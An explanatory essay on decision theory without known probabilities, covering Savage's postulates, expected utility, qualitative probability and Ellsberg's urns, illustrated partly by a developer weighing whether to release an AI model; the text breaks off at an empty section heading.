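# Choosing without probabilities: ranking acts over events and lotteries over outcomes

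## Acts over events and lotteries over probabilities

Decision theory studies how a person or an organisation should choose among options, given what they believe and want. Its best-known branch deals with lotteries, which are options whose outcomes carry stated probabilities, as in roulette. An act is an option whose outcome depends on which event occurs, with no probability attached. For example, a town deciding whether to build a sea wall may know quite well what a flood would cost but have no probability of a flood that all its engineers accept. Ranking lotteries is largely a solved problem, at least for those who accept a few axioms, but ranking acts is harder.

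### One decision, described twice

Suppose an AI developer has trained a new model and must decide whether to release it. The worry is that the model may help people who want to break into computer networks. One adviser describes release as a lottery: a 2% chance of serious misuse and a 98% chance of ordinary benefits. Another describes it as an act: if the model gives attackers serious help, release leads to serious misuse, and if it does not, release brings the ordinary benefits. (The numbers in this example, here and below, are invented.)

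An adviser who gives a 2% chance of serious misuse assumes that someone can defend a probability, that it is 2% rather than 0.5% or 5%, and that the people who have to live with the decision accept it. Suppose the ordinary benefits count as +1, serious misuse as −30, and holding the model back as 0. At 2%, release is worth 0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 30 = 0.38 on average, so it is better than holding back. At 5%, it is worth 0.95 − 1.5 = −0.55, so it is worse. The two options are equal at 1 in 31, or about 3.2%. If the evidence is too weak to distinguish 2% from 5%, the calculation cannot settle whether to release the model.

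In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) used "risk" for uncertainty that can be measured and "uncertainty" for the kind that cannot. *How Is Non-Knowledge Represented in Economic Theory?* (Svetlova and van Elst, 2012) recounts that Knight recognised two sound ways to arrive at a probability, which were counting cases, as with dice, and collecting frequencies over many similar trials. Everything else was an estimate, made where "there is no valid basis of any kind for classifying instances". John Maynard Keynes drew a similar line in 1937. He counted roulette as measurable, but wrote of the price of copper or the rate of interest twenty years ahead, "We simply do not know." A model with abilities that no earlier model had is more like the future price of copper than a roll of a die, because there is no long run of similar releases to count. Economists now usually call uncertainty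 about events whose probabilities are unknown ambiguity, or Knightian uncertainty.

Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti did not accept this distinction. They argued that a person's willingness to bet reveals a probability even where no frequency exists. The statistician Leonard Savage later developed their argument into a full axiomatic theory of choice.

### States, events, outcomes and acts

Savage's vocabulary is still in use, despite the disputes about his theory. In *Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972) defines a state as "a description of the world, leaving no relevant aspect undescribed". Exactly one state is true, and the chooser does not know which. An event is a set of states, and it obtains if the true state is in that set. If each of a dozen eggs may be fresh or rotten, there are 2¹² = 4,096 states. The event "exactly one egg is rotten" contains 12 of them, and "at least one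 egg is rotten" contains all but one.

An outcome, which Savage calls a consequence, is anything that may happen to the person and that the person cares about, such as money, health or the welfare of others. An act is a rule that assigns an outcome to each state. In Savage's example, a cook making an omelette has five good eggs in a bowl and must decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten.

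| Act | The sixth egg is fresh | The sixth egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelette | No omelette, and five good eggs destroyed |
| Break it into a saucer | Six-egg omelette, and a saucer to wash | Five-egg omelette, and a saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | Five-egg omelette, and one good egg destroyed | Five-egg omelette |

Each row is an act, which consists only of the outcomes in that row. If two options had the same outcome in every state, Savage would count them as one act.

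The cook may not know what outcome an act would have in a given state. For example, he may not know whether one rotten egg spoils a six-egg omelette. Savage handles this by splitting the states further. The egg is either good or rotten, and one rotten egg either does or doesn't spoil the omelette, which makes four states, and in each of them every act has a definite outcome. Uncertainty about outcomes thus becomes uncertainty about states. In principle, one could keep splitting until each state was a complete history of the universe. Savage admitted that nobody can work at that scale and that he had no rule for choosing a small set of states to suit a given problem. He thought the choice was a matter of judgement and experience. Listing two states for a model release and leaving out a third takes the same kind of judgement.

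Utility is a number for how good an outcome is. Some rules use only the order of these numbers, while others also use the differences between them. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows the problem with confusing the two. Suppose the numbers record only order. One option gives an even chance of outcomes numbered 2 and 4, and another gives an even chance of outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first option ranks higher. Renumbering the best outcome from 5 to 10 keeps the four outcomes in the same order, but the averages become 3 and 5, and the second option now ranks higher. Averaging utilities therefore requires a scale on which the differences between them are meaningful.

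### Why known probabilities make every pair comparable

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern obtained such a scale from preferences among lotteries. Suppose the six-egg omelette with no washing-up has a utility of 100 and the ruined omelette has a utility of 0. To place the plain five-egg omelette on this scale, we offer the cook a choice between having it for certain and a lottery that gives either the best outcome or the worst. If the cook finds the two equally good when the chance of the best outcome is 80%, the five-egg omelette has a utility of 80. The values 100 and 0 are arbitrary, like the numbers assigned to the freezing and boiling points on a thermometer, but once they are fixed, the cook's preferences determine every other utility.

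Their theorem, which they proved in 1947, rests on four conditions on a person's preferences:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: a person who finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, finds C at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the person's ranking, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
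- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, it stays so when one mixes each of them, in the same proportion, with any third lottery.

Anyone whose preferences meet the four conditions ranks lotteries as if by expected utility. For a lottery L that yields outcome O₁ with probability p₁, O₂ with probability p₂, and so on, the formula is

EU(L) = p₁u(O₁) + p₂u(O₂) + … + pₙu(Oₙ).

Conversely, anyone who ranks lotteries by this formula meets the conditions. The proof that the conditions imply the formula starts with continuity, which makes each outcome as good as some lottery between the best and worst outcomes. Independence allows each outcome to be replaced with its equivalent lottery, so every lottery reduces to a single chance of the best outcome, with the worst as the alternative. Of two lotteries, the person prefers the one with the higher chance. This is why stated probabilities make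 every pair of options comparable, since each option reduces to one number and any two numbers can be ordered.

The omelette shows how much work the probability does. The utilities below are invented.

| Act | Utility if fresh | Utility if rotten | Expected utility, 2% rotten | Expected utility, 10% rotten | Expected utility, 80% rotten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowl | 100 | 0 | 98 | 90 | 20 |
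| Saucer | 95 | 75 | 94.6 | 93 | 79 |
| Throw away | 78 | 80 | 78.04 | 78.2 | 79.6 |

For a cook with fixed tastes, the best act depends on the chance that the egg is rotten. Breaking the egg into the bowl is best below 6.25%, breaking it into the saucer is best from there to about 77%, and throwing it away is best above that.

Transitivity is perhaps the hardest of the conditions to dispute. A person who prefers A to C, yet finds B no worse than A and C no worse than B, will swap A for B, swap B for C, and then pay a little to get A back, ending up with the same thing and less money. Continuity is harder to accept when A is death and the gain from B to C is ten dollars. The usual reply is that people cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar note, and so accept some tiny chance of death for it. Independence has met the most resistance. The French economist Maurice Allais devised a test of it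 in 1953, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents with a hundred numbered tickets, one of which is drawn at random. In the first choice, one option pays $2,400 whatever the ticket. The other pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34, and $2,400 on the rest. Many people take the sure $2,400. The second choice is the same except that tickets 35 to 100 pay nothing under either option, and many of the same people switch to the chance of $2,500. The switch violates independence, because the only change is to tickets on which the two options pay alike. Some theorists conclude that these people are making a mistake, others that the axiom is too strong. They disagree about how to combine probabilities with values, but they all take the probabilities as given.

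### The ordering problem for acts

Without the last three columns of the table, the cook has only two utilities for each act. The principle of dominance still applies. One act dominates another if it is at least as good in every state and better in at least one. It is hard to see why anyone would choose a dominated act, and rejecting one requires no probabilities, only the order of the utilities within each state.

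The problem with dominance is that it seldom applies. If the egg is fresh, breaking it into the bowl is best, then breaking it into the saucer, then throwing it away. If the egg is rotten, the order is reversed, so dominance ranks none of the three pairs of acts. Dominance does rule out a fourth act, breaking the egg into a saucer and discarding it whatever it looks like, because throwing the egg away unopened is better in both states. Dominance applies even less often when there are more states. If a fair coin decided, state by state, which of two acts had the better outcome, one of the acts would dominate the other half of the time with two states, and once in 512 times with ten.

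One could treat acts that dominance leaves unranked as not comparable. Savage conjectured that this would prove "a blind alley", though he added that only an enthusiastic attempt could show whether he was right. His first postulate requires a complete ranking. Many philosophers now deny that rationality demands one and, following Richard Jeffrey, hold only that it should be possible to complete a person's preferences without breaking the other conditions. That is a reasonable view of what a person must believe, but it is less help to the cook, who still has to do something with the egg. Ranking the remaining acts requires something that the table does not contain, such as a judgement about which state is more likely, or a policy on how much weight to give to the bad column.

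Even dominance fails if the states are badly chosen. A smoker might divide the world into two states, "I live to be old" and "I die early". Because the smoker enjoys smoking, it gives the better outcome in each state and so dominates quitting. The argument is absurd because smoking affects which state comes true. States have to be "up to the world", as Briggs (2014) puts it in *Decision Theory, Lecture 1*. Savage's approach fixes the problem by defining the states by how the smoker's body would react to smoking, which the choice does not alter, and including length of life in the outcomes.

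The release decision needs the same care. "Attackers cause serious harm with the model" is a bad column heading because release makes that event more likely. "The model would give attackers serious help if they had it" is better because it is true or false of the finished model whatever the developer decides. Jeffrey's theory avoids the problem by letting the probability of each state vary with the act, but a person without probabilities cannot use it. To choose suitable columns, that person must already have a view about what the decision can influence, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out in its criticism of Savage.

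### Acts that yield lotteries

Real problems often combine uncertainties that have known probabilities with ones that don't. Nobody may have a defensible probability that the new model would give attackers serious help, but there might be good data on how often existing defences stop attackers of a given skill. Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann published a framework in 1963 that covers both. *About Subjective Probability* (Bastianello and Vergopoulos, 2023) reviews their version, in which an act assigns each state a lottery instead of a definite outcome. Anscombe and Aumann called the uncertainty about the state a horse lottery, because the odds of a horse race are a matter of opinion. They called the lottery assigned to each state a roulette lottery, because everybody can agree on the odds of a wheel.

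Suppose that, if the model would give attackers serious help, release leads to serious misuse with probability 40% and to ordinary benefits otherwise. With the utilities used earlier, release is worth 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 30 = −11.4 in that state and 1 in the other. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's formula reduces each cell to a single number, but it does not determine how to weigh −11.4 against 1. The ordering problem therefore remains, but only across the two states, whose probabilities are missing.

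Anscombe and Aumann used the wheel to measure a person's probabilities. The person compares an offer of a prize if a certain horse wins with an offer of the same prize with chance p on the wheel. They defined the person's probability that the horse wins as the value of p at which the person is indifferent between the two offers. The now-standard form of the theorem, which goes back to Peter Fishburn's work of 1970, needs five conditions. Preferences among acts are complete and transitive, they are continuous, they satisfy independence, and the person is not indifferent among all acts. The fifth condition, monotonicity, resembles dominance: if one act yields at least as good a lottery as another in every state, it is at least as good overall. These conditions imply that the person ranks acts by expected utility with a single probability for each state.

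The framework has outlasted the conclusion, mostly because it allows acts to be mixed. A half-and-half mixture of two acts gives, in each state, an even chance of what either act would have given there. For example, one bet might pay 100 if an event occurs and 0 if it does not, while a second bet pays the reverse. Their mixture gives an even chance of 100 and 0 in every state, which is worth 50. Someone who is indifferent between the two bets, and has no idea how likely the event is, might well prefer the mixture because it replaces unknown odds with known ones. Independence rules out this preference, because it requires the mixture to be exactly as good as each bet. In 1989, David Schmeidler, both alone and with Itzhak Gilboa, kept Anscombe and Aumann's acts but weakened independence to allow the preference.

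## When a choice among acts can be turned into a choice among lotteries

Anscombe and Aumann measured a person's probabilities with a wheel whose odds everybody accepted. Nine years earlier, Savage had derived probabilities without a wheel. His theorem places seven conditions on a person's ranking of acts. Anyone who meets them ranks acts as if by expected utility, with a single probability for each event, so each act becomes a lottery over outcomes. According to Abdellaoui and Wakker (2020), in *Savage for dummies and experts*, people regard this theorem as the most convincing justification of Bayesian expected utility. In this debate, a Bayesian holds that a rational person has a probability for everything uncertain.

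| Postulate | What it requires | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | The person can compare any two acts, and the comparisons are transitive. | Substantive |
| P2 | If two acts have the same outcomes outside some event, changing those shared outcomes does not change how the person ranks the acts. | Substantive |
| P3 | The person ranks any two outcomes the same way whichever event occurs, leaving aside events that the person treats as impossible. | Substantive |
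| P4 | Which of two events the person would rather bet on does not depend on the prizes. | Substantive |
| P5 | The person prefers some outcome to some other. | Technical |
| P6 | If the person prefers one act to another, one can divide the states into finitely many events so small that giving either act any outcome at all on one of them leaves the preference as it was. | Technical, though it requires infinitely many states |
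| P7 | If, given some event, an act is at least as good as every outcome another act might yield there, it is at least as good as that act given the event, and likewise for "at least as bad". | Technical |

### From bets to a ranking of events

Suppose an engineer in the town that must decide on a sea wall can have $100 if the next serious flood comes in autumn, or $100 if it comes in spring, and she takes the autumn bet. The prize is the same, so presumably she thinks autumn is more likely. Savage turned this inference into a definition. For a given person, event A is at least as likely as event B if that person finds a bet on A at least as good as a bet on B with the same prizes. By P1, she can compare any two bets, and therefore any two events.

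The definition would fail if her answer changed with the prize. Neth (2023), in *Better Foundations for Subjective Probability*, describes someone who prefers betting on A to betting on B when the bet is one dollar, but prefers B when it is two dollars. No ranking of events explains both choices, and P4 rules them out. P5 is needed because a person who is indifferent among all outcomes is also indifferent among all bets. A monk who has given up every desire might still think rain more likely than snow, but his bets would not reveal it.

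P3 requires that preferences between outcomes not depend on the event in which they occur. Suppose a town council prefers a fire engine to a lifeboat in a drought, and a lifeboat to a fire engine in a flood. If the vehicles themselves count as outcomes, the council's preferences violate P3. The usual remedy is to describe the outcomes more fully, for example by the number of lives each vehicle saves.

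P2 is the sure-thing principle, and it makes the ranking of events additive. The engineer's two bets both lose if the flood comes in summer. If both are changed to win in summer, they still match each other there, so by P2 she must rank them as before and prefer the bet on "autumn or summer" to the bet on "spring or summer". In general, if C overlaps neither A nor B, then A is at least as likely as B exactly when A-or-C is at least as likely as B-or-C. Numerical probabilities have the same property, because adding the same amount to two numbers doesn't change which is larger.

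Savage arrived at P2 from a looser idea. A businessman considering buying a property finds that he would buy if the Democrats won the next election and also if the Republicans won, so he should buy without waiting for the result. Baccelli and Hartmann (2023), in *The Sure-Thing Principle*, point out that Savage used this idea only informally, as a kind of dominance that motivates both P2 and P3. P2 goes further than the businessman's reasoning. People who switch in the Allais choices violate P2 because a payment common to both options affects their ranking.

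According to Dubois, Prade and Sabbadin (1998), in *Qualitative Decision Theory with Sugeno Integrals*, P1 to P5 yield a ranking of events by likelihood that is complete, transitive and additive. No event ranks below the impossible event, and the certain event ranks above it. De Finetti had proposed these conditions in 1931. Economists call a ranking that meets them a qualitative probability. It does not yet assign numbers to events.

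### Small events, unique numbers and expected utility

The numbers come from P6, which Savage defended with a coin that doesn't have to be fair. Suppose the engineer thinks autumn likelier than spring. She can toss the coin ten times, which has 1,024 possible sequences, and the spring bet can be changed so that it also wins on one particular sequence. If that is enough to make her switch to the spring bet, she can toss the coin more times. Twenty tosses have over a million possible sequences, and with enough tosses the extra chance becomes too small to change her choice.

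With P6 in place, Savage could prove that for any number n there is a way to divide the states into n equally likely events. These serve as a ruler. Suppose that, with ten such events, the engineer finds an autumn flood at least as likely as three of them together but less likely than four. Her probability for autumn is then at least 0.3 and below 0.4. With a hundred events, she might place it between 34 and 35. If k(A, n) is the largest number of the n events that A can match, her probability for A is

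p(A) = lim k(A, n)/n as n grows.

Neth compares this to measuring the area of a shape by laying finer and finer grids over it and counting squares. Only one probability assignment fits the whole ranking. For any finite number of mutually exclusive events, the probability that one of them occurs is the sum of their probabilities, but extending this to an infinite sequence of events requires a further axiom.

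Once every event has a probability, each act that has finitely many outcomes becomes a lottery, because the chance of an outcome is the probability of the event on which the act yields it. Savage showed that a person who meets the postulates is indifferent between any two acts that yield the same lottery, and that her ranking of these lotteries meets von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. P2 does the work that independence did there. If act f yields outcome oᵢ on event Eᵢ, she therefore ranks it by

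EU(f) = p(E₁)u(o₁) + p(E₂)u(o₂) + … + p(Eₙ)u(oₙ).

P7 extends the formula to acts with infinitely many outcomes, and in its presence P3 follows from the other postulates.

P6 cannot hold when there are finitely many states, so it fails for the short lists of states that people use. Take the least likely event that is still likelier than the impossible event. P6 would require dividing all the states into events that are each less likely than this one. Each of those events would then be as unlikely as the impossible event, and so would their union, even though together they make up the certain event. A release problem with two states therefore fails P6, unless the states also specify something irrelevant, such as the results of a long run of coin tosses. Neth treats P6 as a condition for measuring beliefs rather than a demand of rationality, which seems right. Someone who has never thought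 about coin tosses may have preferences too coarse to determine a numerical probability, but that does not make her unreasonable.

### A ranking of events that fits no probabilities

De Finetti conjectured that his conditions were enough to guarantee a probability assignment, even without anything like P6. As *Revealed Invariant Preference* (2024) recounts, Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg disproved this in 1959 with a ranking over five states. Number the states 1 to 5, and write {1,3} for the event that the true state is 1 or 3. Their ranking contains four comparisons:

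- {4} is likelier than {1,3}.
- {2,3} is likelier than {1,4}.
- {1,5} is likelier than {3,4}.
- {1,3,4} is likelier than {2,5}.

Probabilities that agreed with them would have to satisfy

p₄ > p₁ + p₃,
p₂ + p₃ > p₁ + p₄,
p₁ + p₅ > p₃ + p₄,
p₁ + p₃ + p₄ > p₂ + p₅.

The left sides of the four inequalities add up to 2p₁ + p₂ + 2p₃ + 2p₄ + p₅, and so do the right sides. The four inequalities can't all hold, because this sum would then be greater than itself.

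Yet a ranking can contain all four comparisons and meet every one of de Finetti's conditions. One such ranking gives the states weights of 1, 2, 5, 6 and 10 and orders events by total weight. The four pairs above tie, at 6, 7, 11 and 12, and no other pair of non-overlapping events does. The ranking breaks each tie in the direction listed, and breaks it the same way when both events gain the same extra states. It is still additive, and it is still transitive because no three events have the same weight. Of the sixteen ways to break the four ties, fourteen agree with some slight adjustment of the weights. Only the listed way and its exact reverse agree with no probabilities. A person who settles close calls by hunch could choose one of those two without noticing.

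Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg also found the missing condition, finite cancellation, which the logician Dana Scott restated in 1964. As *Belief as Willingness to Bet* (2014) explains, it applies to two equally long lists of events in which each state belongs to as many events in one list as in the other. If the events are paired across the lists and each event on the left is at least as likely as its partner on the right, then none may be strictly likelier. In the example, states 1, 3 and 4 each occur twice in each list, and states 2 and 5 occur once in each, so finite cancellation prevents the four comparisons from holding together. Additivity is a special case with lists of two events, and transitivity is one with lists of three. De Finetti's conditions don't rule out the conflict because it takes lists of four to produce it.

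*Probing the Quantitative-Qualitative Divide in Probabilistic Reasoning* (2023) and *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability* (2025) both sketch why Scott's condition is enough. Each event becomes a row of zeros and ones, one digit per state, and each comparison becomes the difference between two rows, so "{4} is likelier than {1,3}" becomes (−1, 0, −1, 1, 0). Finding probabilities requires a weight for each position, chosen so that every strict comparison has a positive weighted total and every tie has a total of zero. Geometrically, a flat surface through the origin must contain the ties and have all the strict comparisons on one side. That is impossible if some of the comparisons add up to a row of zeros, as these four do. Finite cancellation rules out every such case, and dividing the weights by their sum then gives probabilities.

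The repair guarantees that at least one assignment of probabilities fits the ranking, but many may fit. If there are two states and a person thinks state 1 is more likely, any probability above one half for state 1 fits. P6 guarantees that exactly one assignment fits. If a person with the five-state ranking also compared each event with runs of coin tosses and kept to P1 to P6, they would have to give up at least one of the four comparisons.

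### Probabilities without expected utility

Savage's postulates yield both probabilities for events and a rule for ranking lotteries. Machina and Schmeidler (1992), in *A More Robust Definition of Subjective Probability*, separated the two by deriving probabilities from choices without assuming or implying expected utility. A person who meets their conditions is probabilistically sophisticated. She uses her own probabilities to convert each act into a lottery, then ranks the lotteries by some rule that favours better odds of better outcomes. Strzalecki notes that expected utility is one such rule and that many others permit the Allais choices.

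Here is an invented rule of this kind. A cautious person counts a dollar as one unit of utility, but gives the chance of receiving any given amount or less a weight equal to the square root of that chance. A 1% chance of nothing gets a weight of 10%. In the first Allais choice, the risky option is worth about 2,178 to her, so she takes the sure 2,400. In the second choice, the options carry a 66% and a 67% chance of nothing. The square roots of these chances hardly differ, so she takes the $2,500 option, which is worth about 454 to her, over the other, which is worth about 450. She has made both of the popular choices and violated P2, although she treats every ticket as a 1-in-100 chance.

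Machina and Schmeidler dropped P2 and strengthened P4. Consider two acts that differ only on events A and B, which do not overlap. One gives the better of two prizes on A and the worse on B, and the other does the reverse. Under the stronger P4, a person's choice between them depends neither on the prizes nor on what the acts yield outside A and B. Grant, Özsoy and Polak (2008), in *Probabilistic sophistication and stochastic monotonicity in the Savage framework*, observe that this stronger condition restores part of P2, and they reach Machina and Schmeidler's result from Savage's original P4 and a weakened P2. Sarin and Wakker (2000), in *Cumulative dominance and probabilistic sophistication*, more simply start from a qualitative probability and require that a person prefer acts with better odds of good outcomes.

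A person's choice among acts can be turned into a choice among lotteries if she is indifferent between any two acts that give her the same chances of the same outcomes. Someone who makes the Allais choices can meet this condition, even though those choices violate expected utility. In the choices that Daniel Ellsberg devised in 1961, many people prefer known odds to unknown ones in a pattern that no probabilities fit, so their acts do not reduce to lotteries. The dispute over expected utility is therefore separate from the dispute over probability. Two developers could agree that release carries a 2% chance of serious misuse and still disagree about how much caution that calls for.

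A person can even have probabilities without ranking acts by them. Neth derives a unique probability from choices between two-outcome bets. Apart from technical conditions, he requires that the ranking of these bets be complete and transitive and satisfy additivity, and that a sure prize be at least as good as a bet on it. He places no conditions on more complicated acts. In an experiment he cites, most subjects preferred a 10% chance of $12, a 5% chance of $90 and an 85% chance of $96 to a 5% chance of $12, a 5% chance of $14 and a 90% chance of $96. The option they rejected has at least as high a chance of reaching every amount, and a higher chance of reaching some. These people made a mistake, but they may well have had stable views about which events were likelier. Neth's result matters for giving advice, because if we could find a person's probabilities only by assuming that she already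 maximises expected utility, the advice to maximise it would never help anyone.

### Preferences over acts that nobody could perform

Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009), in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, object to the scope of P1, which requires a person to rank every act, where an act is any possible assignment of outcomes to states. Suppose a person can bet on either of two colours in a draw from either of two urns. Only four bets are on offer, but with four states and two outcomes there are 16 conceivable acts to rank. If a release decision has three possible outcomes, and each state specifies what both releasing and holding back would lead to, there are nine states and 3⁹ = 19,683 conceivable acts. One of these acts brings serious misuse in exactly those states where release would have been harmless. Nobody could perform it, and it is hard to see what a preference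 about it would consist of. The developer would also never learn which state was true, since it would see the outcome of only one of the two options.

Neth's result is a partial answer, because bets on events are much easier to imagine than arbitrary acts. But with nine states there are 512 events, and the person must be able to compare all of them.

Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2004) argue in *Rationality of Belief* that completeness differs from transitivity, P2, P3 and P4, which help a person derive new preferences from ones she already has. Transitivity, for example, gives someone who has grounds to prefer f to g and g to h grounds to prefer f to h. Completeness requires a preference between every two acts but doesn't help her find it. The common defence is that people have to choose, and whatever they choose is what they prefer. Gilboa and colleagues reply that this makes preferences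 exist by definition, but doesn't show that they satisfy the remaining axioms or are reasonable. Jeffrey's weaker condition, that it be possible to complete a person's preferences coherently, avoids the objection, but there may be many ways to complete them, with different probabilities and different choices.

They also complain that obeying the axioms does not make a belief well founded. They describe a graduate student who is certain that he is among the best economists in the world. When he fails his exams, he revises his beliefs by Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence. Because he had assigned zero probability to being ordinary, he concludes that his professors are not clever enough to appreciate him. Yet he may satisfy all of Savage's postulates. Svetlova and van Elst make a related point about the theory in general, that the origin of the probabilities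 lies outside Savage's model.

Gilboa and colleagues also deny that a rational person must have probabilities. They imagine a government deciding whether to attack a country that may be building nuclear weapons. Experts disagree about how likely this is, and the best decision at 90% is different from the best decision at 20%. The government could pick 90% and act consistently on it, but few people would accept that as grounds for a war. Assigning equal probabilities to the possibilities does not help much. A Martian who knows nothing about the Earth could put the chance of war at 50%, and Gilboa and colleagues see no reason to call that rational. Equal probabilities are persuasive for a coin or a roulette wheel because of the symmetry in how it works, which most decisions lack.

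Bayesians have several replies. One is that a choice commits you to a view about the probability even if you decline to name a number. With the invented utilities used earlier, a developer that holds its model back acts as if the chance of serious misuse were at least 1 in 31. That is true, but a single choice reveals only a bound, and the developer may have had a different reason for holding back, such as a policy of keeping to the status quo. Another reply is that people who violate the axioms can lose money for certain, like the person with circular preferences who pays to get back to where he started. Gilboa and colleagues answer that such a person would soon notice, and that his mistake is overlooking the later trades. A more serious version of this reply is that competition weeds out those who violate the axioms. It works best where similar choices recur, which is also where frequencies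 are available, so it is weakest for a decision without precedent.

Bayesians can also criticize the alternatives. Nehring describes a 2009 argument by Al-Najjar and Weinstein that theories in which people avoid unknown odds fail to show that Ellsberg's choices are rational. Nehring agrees, but concludes that a rational person should look for robust choices, even if this means violating some standard consistency conditions. Gilboa and colleagues concede that defaults and worst-case rules are less than perfectly rational, and that giving up P2 is not an easy decision. They think consistency and justification can conflict, and that neither always takes priority.

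The two sides disagree less than they seem to about small problems. Savage did not intend his theory for every kind of uncertainty, and Gilboa and colleagues do not object to probabilities over a limited set of states, especially one familiar from similar problems. Binmore (2017) likewise questions whether axioms that work in one environment hold in all of them, and compares the focus on the sure-thing principle with the old focus on Euclid's parallel postulate. For a release without precedent, the critics have the stronger argument about where the probability comes from, because the axioms are useful for checking whether judgements are consistent but cannot supply judgements that nobody has.

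Baccelli (2021) explains in *Expected Utility in 3D* that, even for someone who satisfies all seven postulates, the probability is unique only on the assumption that an outcome has the same utility in every state. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a prize is worth 10 to the engineer in any state and her probability of a flood is 0.2. The prize then contributes 0.2 × 10 = 2 to expected utility if she wins it in a flood and 0.8 × 10 = 8 if she wins it otherwise. A probability of 0.5, with the prize worth 4 in a flood and 16 otherwise, gives the same 2 and 8. No bet can distinguish the two descriptions, and P3 and P4 do not exclude the second. So a probability inferred from bets measures belief only if there is a separate reason to think that the prize is worth the same in every state.

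### Questions to ask before using a probability

A developer that wants to treat release as a lottery can put these questions to the people who will decide. The figures are again invented.

1. Can they compare the critical event with known odds? Ask whether they would rather bet on "the model would give attackers serious help" or on a wheel that wins 1 time in 200, then 1 in 50, then 1 in 10. If they have no answer anywhere between 1 in 200 and 1 in 10, completeness fails where the decision needs it.
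2. Do their answers stay the same when the prize changes, or when both bets also pay out on some third event? People who change their minds may regard the earlier answer as a slip and correct it. If they stand by both answers, their comparisons do not form an additive ranking.
3. Do any probabilities fit all the comparisons together? Checking them one at a time would miss a conflict like the one that Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg found. A computer can search for probabilities that satisfy the whole list of inequalities, and can identify a group that clashes if there are none.
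4. Would the prize be worth as much after a serious attack as without one? If not, the bets measure a mixture of belief and need.
5. Would they be indifferent between releasing the model at what they judge to be a 2% chance of misuse and spinning a wheel with a 2% chance of the same harm? Those who would pay to have the wheel care about more than the odds, and their acts do not reduce to lotteries.
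6. What evidence supports the number, and would the decision change within the range that the evidence allows? If the whole range lies on one side of the earlier break-even point of about 3.2%, the exact figure doesn't matter. If the range includes that point, a developer can satisfy every one of Savage's postulates and still have no good reason to prefer a figure that favours release to one that favours holding back.

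## Testing whether preferences fit any probabilities

Ellsberg proposed some simple bets on coloured balls to test whether a person's choices fit any probabilities. He published them in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* in 1961, when he worked at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute.

### The three-colour urn

An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in a proportion you don't know. You will draw one ball at random, and four bets are on offer.

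| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow (60 with black) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| Red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Suppose people choose first between the bets on red and on black, and then between "red or yellow" and "black or yellow". They very often choose red in the first case and "black or yellow" in the second. Each choice seems sensible on its own. Red wins on exactly 30 balls, whereas black might win on any number from 0 to 60. "Black or yellow" wins on exactly 60 balls, whereas "red or yellow" might win on any number from 30 to 90.

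Now suppose that the person has probabilities r, b and y for the three colours. There are only two prizes, so we can give $100 a utility of 1 and $0 a utility of 0, and the expected utility of each bet is then its chance of winning. Preferring red to black means that

r > b.

Preferring "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" means that

b + y > r + y, and therefore b > r.

They cannot both be true. The argument doesn't depend on a third of the balls being red, so no probabilities for the colors, however unusual, fit both choices. It doesn't depend on the person's attitude to risk either, because with only two prizes, the better bet is the one more likely to win the larger prize. Within each choice, the two bets pay the same amount if a yellow ball is drawn, and changing that shared amount reverses the preference, which violates the sure-thing principle.

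Only the two choices together show the problem. Someone who picks red and then "red or yellow" may think there are fewer than 30 black balls, and someone who picks black and then "black or yellow" may think there are more. A minority pick black and then "red or yellow". They seem to prefer unknown odds, and no probabilities fit their choices either.

Ellsberg's other example uses two urns of 100 balls. One has 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other has red and black balls in an unknown proportion. Most people don't mind which colour they bet on within either urn, but whether they are betting on red or on black, they would rather draw from the known urn. Their preference when betting on red implies that the chance of red from the unknown urn is below one half, and their preference when betting on black implies the same for black. The two chances would then add up to less than 1, although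 one of the colours must come up.

Knight discussed a nearly identical pair of urns in 1921 and thought that a person who did not know the proportion would have to bet as if the chances were equal. Yet many of Ellsberg's respondents still preferred the known urn when its share of winning balls fell to 49 in 100, so they were not just breaking a tie. They switched at some point as the known odds got worse. Every bet could pay nothing, so guarding against the worst outcome alone cannot explain their choices either.

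### How many people choose this way

Ellsberg collected his answers informally, many of them from prominent economists and statisticians. Gérard Debreu and Paul Samuelson followed Savage's axioms or said they would. Jacob Marschak violated them cheerfully. Savage himself violated them and, when Ellsberg last tested him, wanted to stand by his choices. These answers are good evidence that the pattern can persist after careful thought, but they reveal little about how common it is.

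Oechssler and Roomets surveyed 39 experiments of this type in 2015 and found that, on average, slightly more than half of subjects avoided the unknown odds, as Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2023) report in *An Ellsberg paradox for ambiguity aversion*. A decision-maker should therefore not assume that colleagues share her attitude to unknown odds. The attitude also depends on how the bets are presented. Halevy (2007) notes in *Ellsberg Revisited* that when Fox and Tversky had people value a known or an unknown urn without comparing the two, the values did not differ significantly. Someone may not mind that a risky project's odds are unknown when considering it on its own, but mind a good deal when comparing it with a project whose odds are known.

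If missing information causes the pattern, supplying information should weaken it. Ellsberg thought that people who had seen one red and one black ball drawn from the unknown urn were a little less reluctant to bet on it, though they still valued it well below the known urn. But *The impact of statistical learning on violations of the sure-thing principle* describes an experiment in which violations of Savage's theory did not decrease as subjects learned about the odds from samples, so some of those violations must have a cause other than ambiguity.

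### Suspicion and two-stage lotteries

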